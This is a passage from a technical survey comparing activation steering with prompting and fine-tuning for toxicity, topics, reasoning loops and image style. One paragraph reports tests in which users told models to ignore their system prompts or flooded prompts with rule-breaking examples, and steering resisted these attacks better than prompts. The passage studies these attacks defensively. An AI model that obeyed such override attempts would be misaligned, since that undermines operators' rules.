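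Damage from steering can also raise perplexity. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered the base version of Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token. Perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.68. They penalized repeated words, which may have prevented the tight loops that make perplexity low. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, the share of distinct word pairs was the measure most sensitive to moderate steering.

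*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to combine the two measures:

(share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

The carrot loop has 3 distinct pairs out of 17, which gives 0.18² / ln 4.29 ≈ 0.02. The two plain sentences about carrots have 21 out of 23, which gives 0.91² / ln 5.15 ≈ 0.51. The loop has slightly better perplexity than the sentences but a much lower combined score.

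### Steering fewer tokens

Steering only some of the tokens can avoid some of the loss in fluency. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether to steer each token, with a fixed probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them.

*Right Token, Right Time* chooses the tokens instead. At each token, the method measures how far the activation falls short of a target level along the steering direction. It uses this error, e, and a running average of past errors, ē, to set the probability of steering:

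new ē = (1 − β) · old ē + β · e

probability = p₀ + κₚ · e + κᵢ · ē

The method limits the result to between 0 and 1. The constant p₀ sets roughly how many tokens to steer overall, and the two κs weight the current error and the running average. With β = 0.2, one token with an error of 1 raises the running average from 0 to 0.2, while five in a row raise it to 0.67. A text that keeps drifting from the target therefore gets more steering than one with a single stray word.

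When this method steered about half the tokens to reduce toxicity in Gemma, perplexity was 23.9 and the share of distinct word pairs was 0.90, both almost the same as without steering. For adding fear or sadness, steering half the tokens achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of steering all of them. Steering can therefore work without the loss of fluency that Macocco and colleagues found. But the penalty on repetition also helped here, and the steering methods they tested had none.

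### Whether steering is better at removal in general

Eshraghi and colleagues' experiments partly support the contrast between adding and removing. They compared steering with a carefully written prompt on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On both models, random steering of half the tokens or fewer reduced toxicity more than the prompt did. With enough tokens steered, it also beat the prompt at adding an emotion in three of four cases, the exception being sadness on Gemma. Steering's advantage may reflect the models more than the tasks, because Eshraghi and colleagues used what they describe as base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

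The evidence favours prompting for removing topics. Wu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models on keeping a topic out of their answers. A system prompt scored between 1.396 and 1.447 out of 2, depending on the model and set of topics, while their trained steering vector scored between 0.834 and 1.205. Steering did better than prompting when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In another attack, users filled the prompt with examples that broke the rule against mentioning the topic. On Gemma-3 12B, steering withstood this attack much better than a system prompt placed before the user's text, and about as well as one placed after it.

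These results suggest that the outcome depends on whether the rest of the text conflicts with the instruction. TET prompts are written to provoke toxic responses, and an instruction to be polite has to compete with them for the model's attention. A steering vector doesn't, because it acts directly on the activations at each token. Macocco and colleagues cannot tell whether this explains the result or whether steering is better at removal in general, because they only tried to remove toxicity. They also accept that automatically optimized prompts might do better than their fixed instructions.

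The poor result for fine-tuning is less convincing, because in the LinEAS experiments, which used the same collection of test prompts, a LoRA trained by reinforcement learning reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all four models. Fine-tuning can evidently remove toxicity well with a suitable reward, whereas Macocco and colleagues trained their LoRA only to imitate examples. They kept it at rank 2 because ranks 4 and 8 did no better, but they tested this on topics, so the settings may not have suited toxicity.

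Few other experiments test steering, prompting and fine-tuning on removal. Ostermann and colleagues note that most papers compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, but seldom with fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues did not test LoRA on removing topics. Braun and colleagues could not measure how well toxicity was removed, because their summaries contained almost none to begin with.

### Why instruction-tuned models seemed to resist

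The failure on instruction-tuned models matters because the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned. But such models can be steered towards a topic, since Wu and colleagues' trained vectors and the prompt-imitating method both worked well on instruction-tuned Gemma models in the AxBench tests.

Ye and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they used simple averaged vectors and everyday topics, including cats, dogs and couches, which Macocco and colleagues also used. They counted an answer as a success only if it mentioned the topic and stayed readable, so "cat cat cat" was a failure. The table shows success rates on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with a difference of means, where only the source of the activations changes.

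| Text used to compute the vector | Activations taken from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the topic | average of all tokens | 0.185 |
| Answers about the topic | last token | 0.314 |
| Instruction to mention the topic | last token | 0.709 |
| Instruction and answer | last token | 0.847 |

The vectors in Macocco and colleagues' experiments resemble those in the first two rows. For instruction-tuned models, they placed each training sentence in a conversation where the user says "Tell me something", without asking for the topic, and the model replies with the sentence. This fixed opening may also have weakened Linear-AcT, which averages activations over tokens. The opening's tokens have the same activations whatever the topic, so if the average includes them, 20 such tokens before a 20-token sentence would halve the measured difference between topics.

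Ye and colleagues improved their vectors further by removing the part of a prompt's activation that it shares with other prompts. For dogs, the full prompt contains an instruction, some examples, a question and an unfinished answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They take the activation at the end of the full prompt and subtract the activation at the end of the same question and unfinished answer without the instruction and examples. What remains should mostly represent the shift towards dogs. Subtracting this instead of ordinary negative examples raised the average success of mean-based vectors across topics, styles, refusal and nonsense from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama-3.1-8B.

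These scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single preset strength would achieve. That may be another reason for the gap with Macocco and colleagues' results. Training the vector also helps, as Wu and colleagues showed on AxBench.

The number of steered layers is a less likely explanation. Macocco and colleagues steered all layers, while Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each steered one. But Heyman and Vandeputte also steered all layers and did well. They think varying the strength by token is probably part of the reason. It can't be essential, though, because their vectors with constant strength nearly matched or beat prompting on the same topics.

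A model may also correct itself while being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models away from the subject of a question and found that they sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8 per cent of cases, and smaller models did it less often. This is too rare to explain a nearly complete failure to add a topic.

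None of this explains why the same three methods worked on base models and failed on their instruction-tuned versions. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show that good vectors can steer instruction-tuned models but don't rule out that those models are harder to steer. Macocco and colleagues compared both versions but did not report searching for the best strength on each. Instruction tuning may make a model harder to steer, or it may only change which vectors and strengths work. An experiment that tuned vectors and strengths separately for each version could distinguish these explanations.

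## When a steering vector and a weight change are the same thing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and steering changes its activations, but a layer's weights affect the output only through the activations they produce. Some weight changes therefore do exactly what steering does. This became a subject of public argument in November 2026, when researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had improved a smaller model's mathematics by editing its weights. A group at the University of California, San Diego replied that the edit was a form of steering.

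### How Astra stopped the loops

The smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 0.8 billion parameters. In its thinking mode it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its length limit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. They told Astra that this looping might be a problem but not how to fix it. Astra could inspect the weights through Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the scores before and after the edit, in per cent.

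| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The edit in Barry's *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) began with an ordinary difference of means. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the mean residual-stream activations for the two versions, scaled to length one, gives a vector u, the direction in which the residual stream shifts when the model loops.

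Astra then changed the last matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19. The matrix, W, turns 3,584 hidden activations into the 1,024 numbers that the network adds to the residual stream. Each hidden activation hⱼ multiplies one column of the matrix, wⱼ, and the sum of the results is the output. The edit changes a column by the rule

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

If u = (0, 1) and a column is (3, 2), then α = 1 changes the column to (3, 0), which no longer contributes to looping. With α = 6, the column becomes (3, −10), which pushes the model away from looping whenever the column's hidden activation is positive.

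The unedited model solved about 9 per cent of the practice problems. Editing every column in both layers raised this to 33 per cent at α = 1 and 48 per cent at α = 3, while the same kind of edit along a random direction reached only 12.5 per cent. The final version solved 55 per cent, using α = 6 on only the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most along u in looping text. It changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

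Astra made only one attempt at each budget, so nobody knows how much a second attempt would differ. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that with 25 batches instead of 50, the MATH-500 score was only 14.1 per cent, and the IFEval score was lower than with 10 batches.

### Deriving the equivalence

Suppose a layer turns its input a into Wa + b, where b is a bias, a fixed list of numbers that the layer always adds. Steering the output with a constant vector v gives

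(Wa + b) + v = Wa + (b + v)

Adding v to the bias b therefore has exactly the same effect as adding v at every token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) treats trained steering vectors as a way to adapt only a model's biases.

A change to the matrix makes the push depend on the input. Let s be a list of numbers as long as a, and add to W the matrix vsᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢsⱼ. Then

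(W + vsᵀ)a = Wa + (s·a)v

The output moves along v by an amount that depends on how well the input matches s. For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a = (1, 1). Then Wa = (2, 1). With s = (0.5, 0) and v = (0, 4), s·a is 0.5, and steering gives (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (2, 3). The matrix vsᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the edited matrix W + vsᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 1). Multiplying it by a also gives (2, 3). For the input (0, 1), s·a is zero, so steering and the edited matrix both leave the output at (1, 1).

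Astra's edit has this form because it changes every column by a multiple of the same vector, u. Those multiples make up s, with sⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the 64 edited columns and zero for the rest. At each token, the edited layer adds an extra (s·h)u to the residual stream. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the edit as a special case of steering in which the strength depends on the current activations, and calls s a sensing vector. The edit changes 131,072 weights, but written as steering it takes only 1,152 numbers, with 1,024 for u and 64 non-zero entries for each of the two sensing vectors.

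Takehi and colleagues had presented the edit as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Wang and colleagues thought Astra acted like a clever researcher who combined a known steering technique with well-chosen synthetic data. The algebra can't settle this disagreement because it shows what the edit does, not how Astra found it. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra wrote Python programs and tested its changes on practice problems, whereas in other experiments in the same post it had only the raw numbers.

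*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each feed-forward neuron as a steering vector with a gate, because the neuron adds a fixed column of the output matrix, multiplied by its activation. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-dependent steering works in almost the same way as adding one such neuron to a layer.

### Better versions of the same correction

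Splitting the edit into a direction and a sensing vector makes it possible to improve each part separately. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained the sensing vector, and found that this made the correction more effective. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own reasoning.

Barry replaced the search for the sensing vector with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. It looks for an s that pushes strongly away from u on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones, with the smallest possible sum of absolute entries. Astra had spent about eight hours on this part of the problem, while Barry's solver took about a minute per solution. The table compares the results in per cent.

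| Version | Columns per layer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 64 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 8 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own text | 8 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

Eight columns per layer did about as well as 64. Here too, the synthetic texts gave a better direction on the two mathematics tests, though only by about four points, but not on IFEval. Both programs used the layers Astra had picked, so they don't replace its whole search.

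Adding a constant vector can also stop the loops. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough. In each of the first three layers, the largest gradients were concentrated on the weights that multiply the activation that varied least from token to token. If an activation is always close to 10, changing its column of weights by (0, 0.4) adds about (0, 4) to the output at every token, as a bias would. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, so the training had in effect created some. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to the weight columns for those activations.

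Syed's constant push and Astra's edit seem to help in different ways. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model finished and correctly answered 39.5 per cent of the MATH-500 problems with Syed's edit and 6.7 per cent with Astra's. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit did better, scoring 52.1 per cent compared with about 45.6 for Syed's. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength gave 62.2 per cent and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

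### One formula for all three kinds of change

*Why Steering Works* (2026) puts fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into a single formula for what a layer computes:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here ΔW and Δb are the changes, and m₁ and m₂ set how strongly they apply. Fine-tuning a layer changes both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b. A LoRA's strength is therefore adjustable too, and people who make images already use this to turn an artistic style up or down.

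The formula defines steering too narrowly for several of the methods covered so far. It fits a constant vector, but steering with a sensing vector corresponds to a change in W. So does Linear-AcT, the version of Activation Transport that replaces each activation a with ωa + β. If a is the output of a layer, an operator can get the same effect by multiplying the matching row of W and entry of b by ω, then adding β to that entry. For T(a) = 3a − 1, the operator triples the row and the bias entry, then subtracts 1 from the bias entry. This doesn't work with the limit that Rodríguez and colleagues impose when removing a property, because changing only the values within a certain range is not a linear operation.

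A LoRA is likewise a sum of steering vectors. Its addition to the weights, ABᵀ, equals v₁s₁ᵀ + v₂s₂ᵀ + …, where the vᵢ are the columns of A and the sᵢ are the columns of B. Applied to an input a, it adds

(s₁·a)v₁ + (s₂·a)v₂ + …

A rank-8 LoRA on one matrix therefore amounts to eight steering vectors, each with its own sensing vector. They shift the matrix's output, which may be the queries inside an attention layer rather than the residual stream.

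### Where steering and weight changes part

Full fine-tuning of a square matrix with 4,096 rows can change its output along up to 4,096 directions at once, and fine-tuning usually changes many matrices together. This gives it room to add new information, such as the 1,000 new facts it taught a model in Chen and Arditi's experiment. A constant vector pushes in the same direction for every question, so it cannot supply a different answer to each of a thousand questions.

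Small edits share this limitation, even though they change weights. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the loops in Qwen let it finish answers it could already work out, without making it better at mathematics.

A weight change also stays on when it isn't needed. The makers of Qwen3.5-0.8B warn that its thinking mode is prone to loops, and they leave that mode off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored between 44.0 and 51.7 per cent on MATH-500 with thinking off, depending on how the tester counted answers. Turning thinking off did about as well as the edit. In another replication, the edit lowered the score with thinking off from 45.8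 to 43.6 per cent, with slightly smaller losses on GSM8K and IFEval. An operator who made the same correction by steering could limit it to thinking mode and avoid these losses.

Steering can also vary within an answer on a schedule set outside the model. Zhu and Zhu, for instance, steered only the first few tokens of a reply. A fixed weight change acts on every token, including those in the prompt, and its effect varies only with the activations.

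A steering vector and a weight change differ less in reversibility. An operator can restore an edited model by subtracting the change if someone kept a record of it, and Takehi and colleagues published theirs.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes training two small fine-tunes, one for a behaviour and one for its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. The difference is the weight version of a contrastive steering vector, and the operator can add any multiple of it to the model's weights. The method changed traits such as sycophancy and often generalised further than activation steering, but it needs two training runs for each behaviour.

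### Steering against fine-tuning with ten examples

Two members of the San Diego group had already compared sensing vectors with fine-tuning before the argument over Astra. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduced a method they call CLAS, which changes the activation after every layer by the rule

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

The steering vector d comes from a probe trained to recognise the concept, and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the sensing vector c and the constant c₀, to make the example answers more probable. If c is zero, the rule is ordinary steering with a constant strength. Unlike Astra's edit, CLAS cannot be merged into an existing weight matrix, because c is applied to the residual stream itself, which the model carries forward without multiplying it by any weights.

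Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with constant steering, a rank-1 LoRA, and a rank-1 version of ReFT, the family of trained activation edits that includes LoReFT. They used four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation into Chinese or French, writing solutions in C++ and avoiding repetition. The prompts did not mention the task. Every method was given ten prompts with example answers for each task.

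CLAS beat constant steering in nearly every combination of model and task. It had the highest average of the steering methods on all four models, with each of the three kinds of probe used to find the direction, and it matched or exceeded LoRA and ReFT. Each task had only 50 test prompts, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, and an average over 11 tasks has one of about 2. Small differences on single tasks are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

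The steering methods also had more data, because the probes were trained on another 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task. Labels take less work to produce than written answers, but LoRA and ReFT could not use them. A rank-1 LoRA on one matrix per layer is also smaller than the LoRAs developers normally train.

Hsu and colleagues claim the advantage over fine-tuning only for small amounts of data, perhaps because CLAS is less likely to overfit when it has only ten examples. In a layer with 4,096 activations, it trains 4,097 numbers and takes the direction as given. With more examples, LoRA and ReFT can learn directions suited to the task, while CLAS has to keep its original direction. How much data they need to overtake CLAS probably depends on the task and on how well they are tuned. On AxBench, which supplies dozens of examples per concept, a trained constant vector still beat LoRA on three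 of four models.

In CLAS, a trained sensing vector could steer the model on several tasks even along a random direction, although probe directions generally worked better. A random direction had done almost nothing in Astra's trials, but there the strength came from a formula, not from training. Much of the control in CLAS must therefore come from setting when and how strongly to steer. The probe directions also detected concepts accurately, so an operator using CLAS can monitor a concept and steer it with the same vector. The directions that LoRA and ReFT had learned detected concepts only slightly better than random ones.

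DSAS, a gated steering method, did no better than constant steering here, despite its good results on toxicity. Hsu and colleagues point out that it still uses a single overall strength for all layers. The tests may also have put it at a disadvantage, because a gate is most useful for leaving harmless inputs unsteered, and every prompt in these tests was supposed to be steered.

### Steering as a form of adaptation

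Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering belongs with prompting and fine-tuning as a way of adapting a model, although it grew out of interpretability research, where experimenters changed activations to learn what those activations do. They need only assume that enough concepts, not all, correspond closely enough to straight directions for steering to work in practice. They propose judging every method by the same eight criteria. In the table, + means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, − means they regularly report its absence as a drawback, and 0 means the evidence is mixed or thin.

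| Criterion | Prompting | LoRA | Difference-based steering | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable under repeated or varied inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation: works in settings absent from training | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Low computing cost | + | + | + | 0 |
| Low data needs | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability: combines with other adaptations | + | + | 0 | 0 |
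| Usability | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | + |

Full fine-tuning, in their account, is reliable and generalises well, but it is expensive, needs a lot of data and is hard to undo.

The table's criteria are more useful than some of its ratings. Difference-based steering gets a plus for reliability, but Braun and colleagues found that it shifted answers in the wrong direction on about a third of multiple-choice questions. It also gets a plus for specificity, although Bas and Novak's steered answers lost much of their relevance and coherence. LoRA gets a plus for composability, even though Ostermann and colleagues themselves write that combining several LoRAs cleanly remains difficult. The table has no criterion for how well a method reaches its target, which is where prompting and simple steering differed most on AxBench.

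### Comparing the costs

A simple steering vector needs the least data of the methods that act inside the model. Astra used four pairs of short texts for its direction. CLAS also needs written answers, which OpenAI's o3-mini had to write for five of the 11 tasks. Fine-tuning can require nearly as little supplied data when the model generates its own examples, as Syed's model did.

Computing time depends more on the search than on the type of change. Astra's best attempt took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including a service outage of nearly five hours, while Syed's gradient training took minutes. For steering with a constant strength, the slow part is usually the sweep over strengths, because the model has to generate new answers at each one. CLAS avoids this by training on existing answers, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model per example.

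Storage differs by several orders of magnitude. The next table shows the calculation for a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, at two bytes per number.

| What the operator stores | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| Constant vectors at all layers | 131,072 | 0.26 MB |
| CLAS at all layers | 262,176 | 0.52 MB |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one square matrix per layer | 2,097,152 | 4.2 MB |
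| Fully fine-tuned copy | 7 billion | 14 GB |

A few megabytes take little space, so the storage saved compared with a LoRA matters only to an operator who keeps thousands of adaptations, while the storage saved compared with full copies of the model matters with far fewer.

Steering and weight editing both require access to the model's internals, but steering also needs software that can intervene while the model runs. An edited model with the same architecture as the original runs in ordinary software, so anyone could download the corrected Qwen and use it without knowing how the correction works. Folding a constant vector into a model without bias terms is less convenient, because the operator has to add a bias or find a nearly constant activation to use in its place.

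A service with many users has a reason to keep the change separate from the weights. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together with one copy of the weights, so a change stored in the weights affects every request in the group. With steering, the server can add one vector to the first user's activations, another to the second's, and none to the third's. It can do the same with an unmerged LoRA by computing the (sᵢ·a)vᵢ terms separately for each request. That takes more computation than adding a constant vector, but a rank-1 LoRA takes about as much as steering with a sensing vector, since the two perform the same operation.

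## Setting the strength of an artistic style in images

People who generate images with a style LoRA often adjust its multiplier to get more or less of the style. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, built a control that adjusts style strength by changing a diffusion model's activations. In their tests, it added more style than a LoRA for a similar loss of content. The control has to be trained, so it lies between a plain steering vector and fine-tuning.

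### How the control works

Wu and Summa worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left its weights unchanged. A small network takes the average of the text encoder's vectors for the prompt and turns it into a code of 16 numbers. At each of nine blocks in the middle and expanding parts of the U-Net, a trained layer converts this code into a scale γ and a shift β for every feature. The block then adds the following to each feature:

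s · f(t) · (γ · ĥ + β)

Here ĥ is the feature's value after normalisation, which puts all features on a similar scale. The user sets the strength s, from 0 to 2. The gate f(t) rises from close to 0 in early denoising steps towards 1 in later ones, because early steps mostly settle a picture's layout, while later steps refine its texture and style. If ĥ = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the block adds 0.3 at s = 1 late in the process, and 0.6 at s = 2. Early on, with f(t) = 0.1, it adds only 0.03 at s = 1.

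At s = 0 the added term is zero, so the model produces exactly its original image, which is a useful guarantee. The same is true of a LoRA with a multiplier of 0.

The scale and shift resemble those of Activation Transport, except that they depend on the prompt and come from gradient training. For each style, Wu and Summa used about 250 pictures from the ArtBench collection of artworks and trained 0.88 million parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the number in the U-Net. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Codes longer than 16 numbers did not significantly improve the results.

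### Style gained for content lost

Two scores measure the result, and both use CLIP, the network that represents pictures and texts in a shared space. Content preservation is the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the steered and unsteered pictures. To measure style, Wu and Summa averaged CLIP's representations of artworks in the target style that they had not used in training. The style shift is how much steering increases a picture's similarity to that average. If the similarity rises from 0.500 to 0.524, the style shift is 0.024.

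They trained a LoRA of similar size (0.80 million numbers) on the same Art Nouveau pictures for the same number of steps. The table compares the two at settings that preserve content to a similar degree.

| Steering: content preserved | LoRA: content preserved | Steering: style shift | LoRA: style shift | Steering's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (s = 0.5) | 0.972 (multiplier 0.25) | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
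| 0.931 (s = 1.0) | 0.930 (multiplier 0.5) | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
| 0.867 (s = 1.5) | 0.877 (multiplier 0.75) | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

The match in the last row is loose because steering also changed the content more. Linear interpolation between the steering results at 1.0 and 1.5 gives a style shift of about 0.042 at a preservation of 0.877, which reduces the advantage to about 67 per cent. Wu and Summa's introduction gives a range of 30 to 36 per cent, smaller than the one in their table, and they do not explain the difference.

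It is sensible to compare methods at settings that preserve the image equally, because their strengths have no common unit. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing steering with LoRA-based sliders on styles such as watercolour and pencil sketch within limits on how much the image may change. It notes that a strength of 1 is the training strength for both methods but changes the image by a different amount in each.

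Each increase in s raised the style shift and lowered content preservation for all four styles tested (Art Nouveau, Impressionism, Renaissance and ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style). The rank correlation between strength and style shift was therefore 1.0, but it measures only order, so the steps can still be unequal. In the table, the first two half-steps of s add 0.0125 and 0.0115 to the style shift, and the next adds 0.0209. The LoRA's three steps are more even, adding 0.0094, 0.0076 and 0.0079, but they cover a narrower range of style shift.

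The style shift also rose steadily on SDXL, but the images lost more of their content than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An Art Nouveau shift of 0.015 came with a content preservation of 0.846, compared with 0.974 for a shift of 0.0125 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With ukiyo-e at s = 1.5, preservation fell to 0.698, and the images also matched their prompts less well.

No people rated the pictures, so nobody knows how visible a style shift of 0.024 is. Wu and Summa repeated some measurements with another version of CLIP and with LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two images, but neither replaces human judgement of style. The models are also old, and the method would need adapting for newer image generators built on transformers, which normalise their activations differently.

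### Why the LoRA reversed

As the multiplier rose from 0.75 to 1, the LoRA's content preservation dropped sharply, and by 1.5, raising the multiplier no longer strengthened the style. Wu and Summa call this "style collapse". They also tried a variant called rsLoRA, which scales the update differently. Its style shift rose until the effective strength reached 1.25, then fell from 0.035 to 0.027 at 1.5, while the damage to the picture's structure kept growing.

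They attribute the reversal to the number of separate changes in a LoRA. Raising its multiplier amplifies thousands of independently trained numbers in different layers, whereas their own control passes everything through one short code. But a multiplier of 1 normally applies the change as trained, so the reversal happened outside the range people usually use. Within that range, the three LoRA results in the table rise steadily.

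The gate may matter more than the short code. When Wu and Summa removed it, their control also disrupted the content, and its effect stopped rising steadily at high strengths. They describe no gate on the LoRA, and a LoRA with the same gate would have been a fairer baseline. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) had shown that a LoRA can have one. They ran the original model for the first steps and switched the LoRA on for the rest, which widened the range of multipliers that left the picture's structure intact.

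Three other baselines did worse than steering. One was a ControlNet, a large trained branch that feeds extra signals into the U-Net. It reached a style shift of 0.045, but its content preservation was only 0.59. People mostly use ControlNets to impose a layout or a pose rather than a style.

A single fixed direction, the baseline closest to an ordinary steering vector, achieved about 69 per cent of the style shift at equal preservation. Wu and Summa extracted this direction from the changes their trained control makes, so the result does not show how well a difference of means would work.

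The last baseline needs no training and mixes features from a reference picture into the U-Net's skip connections. It nearly matched steering on style, at 0.022 against 0.025, but altered the structure almost three times as much. Steering's score of 0.025 is puzzling because the LoRA comparison implies that steering would score about 0.04 at a preservation of about 0.88. The LoRA itself scored 0.025, so if both comparisons used the same settings, steering's largest advantage in the table would disappear.

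The trained control added about 8 per cent to the running time. Wu and Summa describe its training as about twice as fast as the LoRA's, but in their timings each step took about a quarter less time (91.7 milliseconds, compared with 125 for the LoRA).

### Sliders trained from pairs of prompts

Gandikota and colleagues wanted to adjust one attribute of an image without changing the rest. Prompting does this poorly because the image depends on the prompt and the starting noise together, so changing "person" to "old person" can produce a different person in a different place.

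Their method builds guidance into a LoRA. For a slider that controls age, the LoRA learns to turn the model's noise estimate for "person" into

estimate(person) + η · [estimate(old person) − estimate(young person)]

If the three estimates at some point in the image are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.55, then η = 2 gives a target of 0.50 + 2 × (0.62 − 0.55) = 0.64. After training, the user can keep the prompt as "person" and set the age with the LoRA's multiplier. A negative multiplier makes the person younger.

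A slider trained on a single pair of prompts can also make unwanted changes. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeated each pair with several added words, such as the names of races, and trained on the sum of the differences. This reduced the share of images in which the age slider changed a person's apparent race or gender from 36 per cent to 10 per cent.

They compared sliders with two prompt-based methods. Prompt-to-Prompt edits a picture by changing a word of the prompt while reusing the cross-attention from the original. Prompt composition starts with the plain prompt and adds guidance from a second prompt, such as "old person", in the later steps. The table shows how much each method increased the picture's CLIP match with the requested attribute, with the LPIPS distance from the original picture in brackets.

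| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt | Prompt composition | Concept slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 (0.15) | 3.14 (0.13) | 3.93 (0.06) |
| Hair | 3.45 (0.15) | 5.14 (0.15) | 5.59 (0.10) |
| Sky | 0.43 (0.15) | 1.55 (0.14) | 1.56 (0.13) |
| Rust | 7.67 (0.25) | 6.67 (0.18) | 7.60 (0.09) |

Prompt composition changed the intended attribute almost as well as the sliders did, so the sliders' main advantage was that they changed the rest of the picture less. None of these four attributes is an artistic style, although the paper also shows sliders for styles.

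Sliders can also control things that are hard to describe in words. Gandikota and colleagues trained one from pairs of faces that differed in eye size, and it enlarged the average eye area by a factor of 2.75. An artist could define a style the same way, with a few before-and-after pictures.

One of the paper's tests with human raters shows why automatic scores need checking. A slider meant to repair distorted objects made pictures look more realistic to most raters in about 80 per cent of 250 pairs. But FID, a standard automatic measure of image quality, improved when the slider moved the opposite way, towards more distortion.

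### Whether equal steps look equal

A slider is easier to use if equal movements produce equal changes in the picture. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) found in *FreeSliders* that concept sliders and similar methods lack this property. An age slider may skip several decades between one setting and the next. The useful range also differs between concepts, and the usual evaluation range of −3 to 3 can miss most of it.

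The remedy first tries strengths up to 16 and, at each one, divides the image's match with the concept by its distance from the original. The scale ends at the largest strength where this ratio stays above a set threshold. The method then fits a curve to the measured changes and spaces the settings so that each step changes the concept by about the same amount. On images, this raised the overall score of concept sliders from 2.26 to 3.11. But the calibration needs 390 trial images and about 31 minutes for each concept, longer than the 22 minutes it takes to train the slider.

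Ezra and colleagues also showed that the LoRA is unnecessary. Their method computes the three noise estimates directly at each later step, which takes about 40 per cent more computation than running a trained slider. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it covered a slightly wider range of each concept than concept sliders (2.85 against 2.54) and changed the rest of the picture less (0.018 against 0.062). Prompt-to-Prompt had a range of only 0.57, and the methods hardly differed in smoothness.

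### Changes at the core of the U-Net

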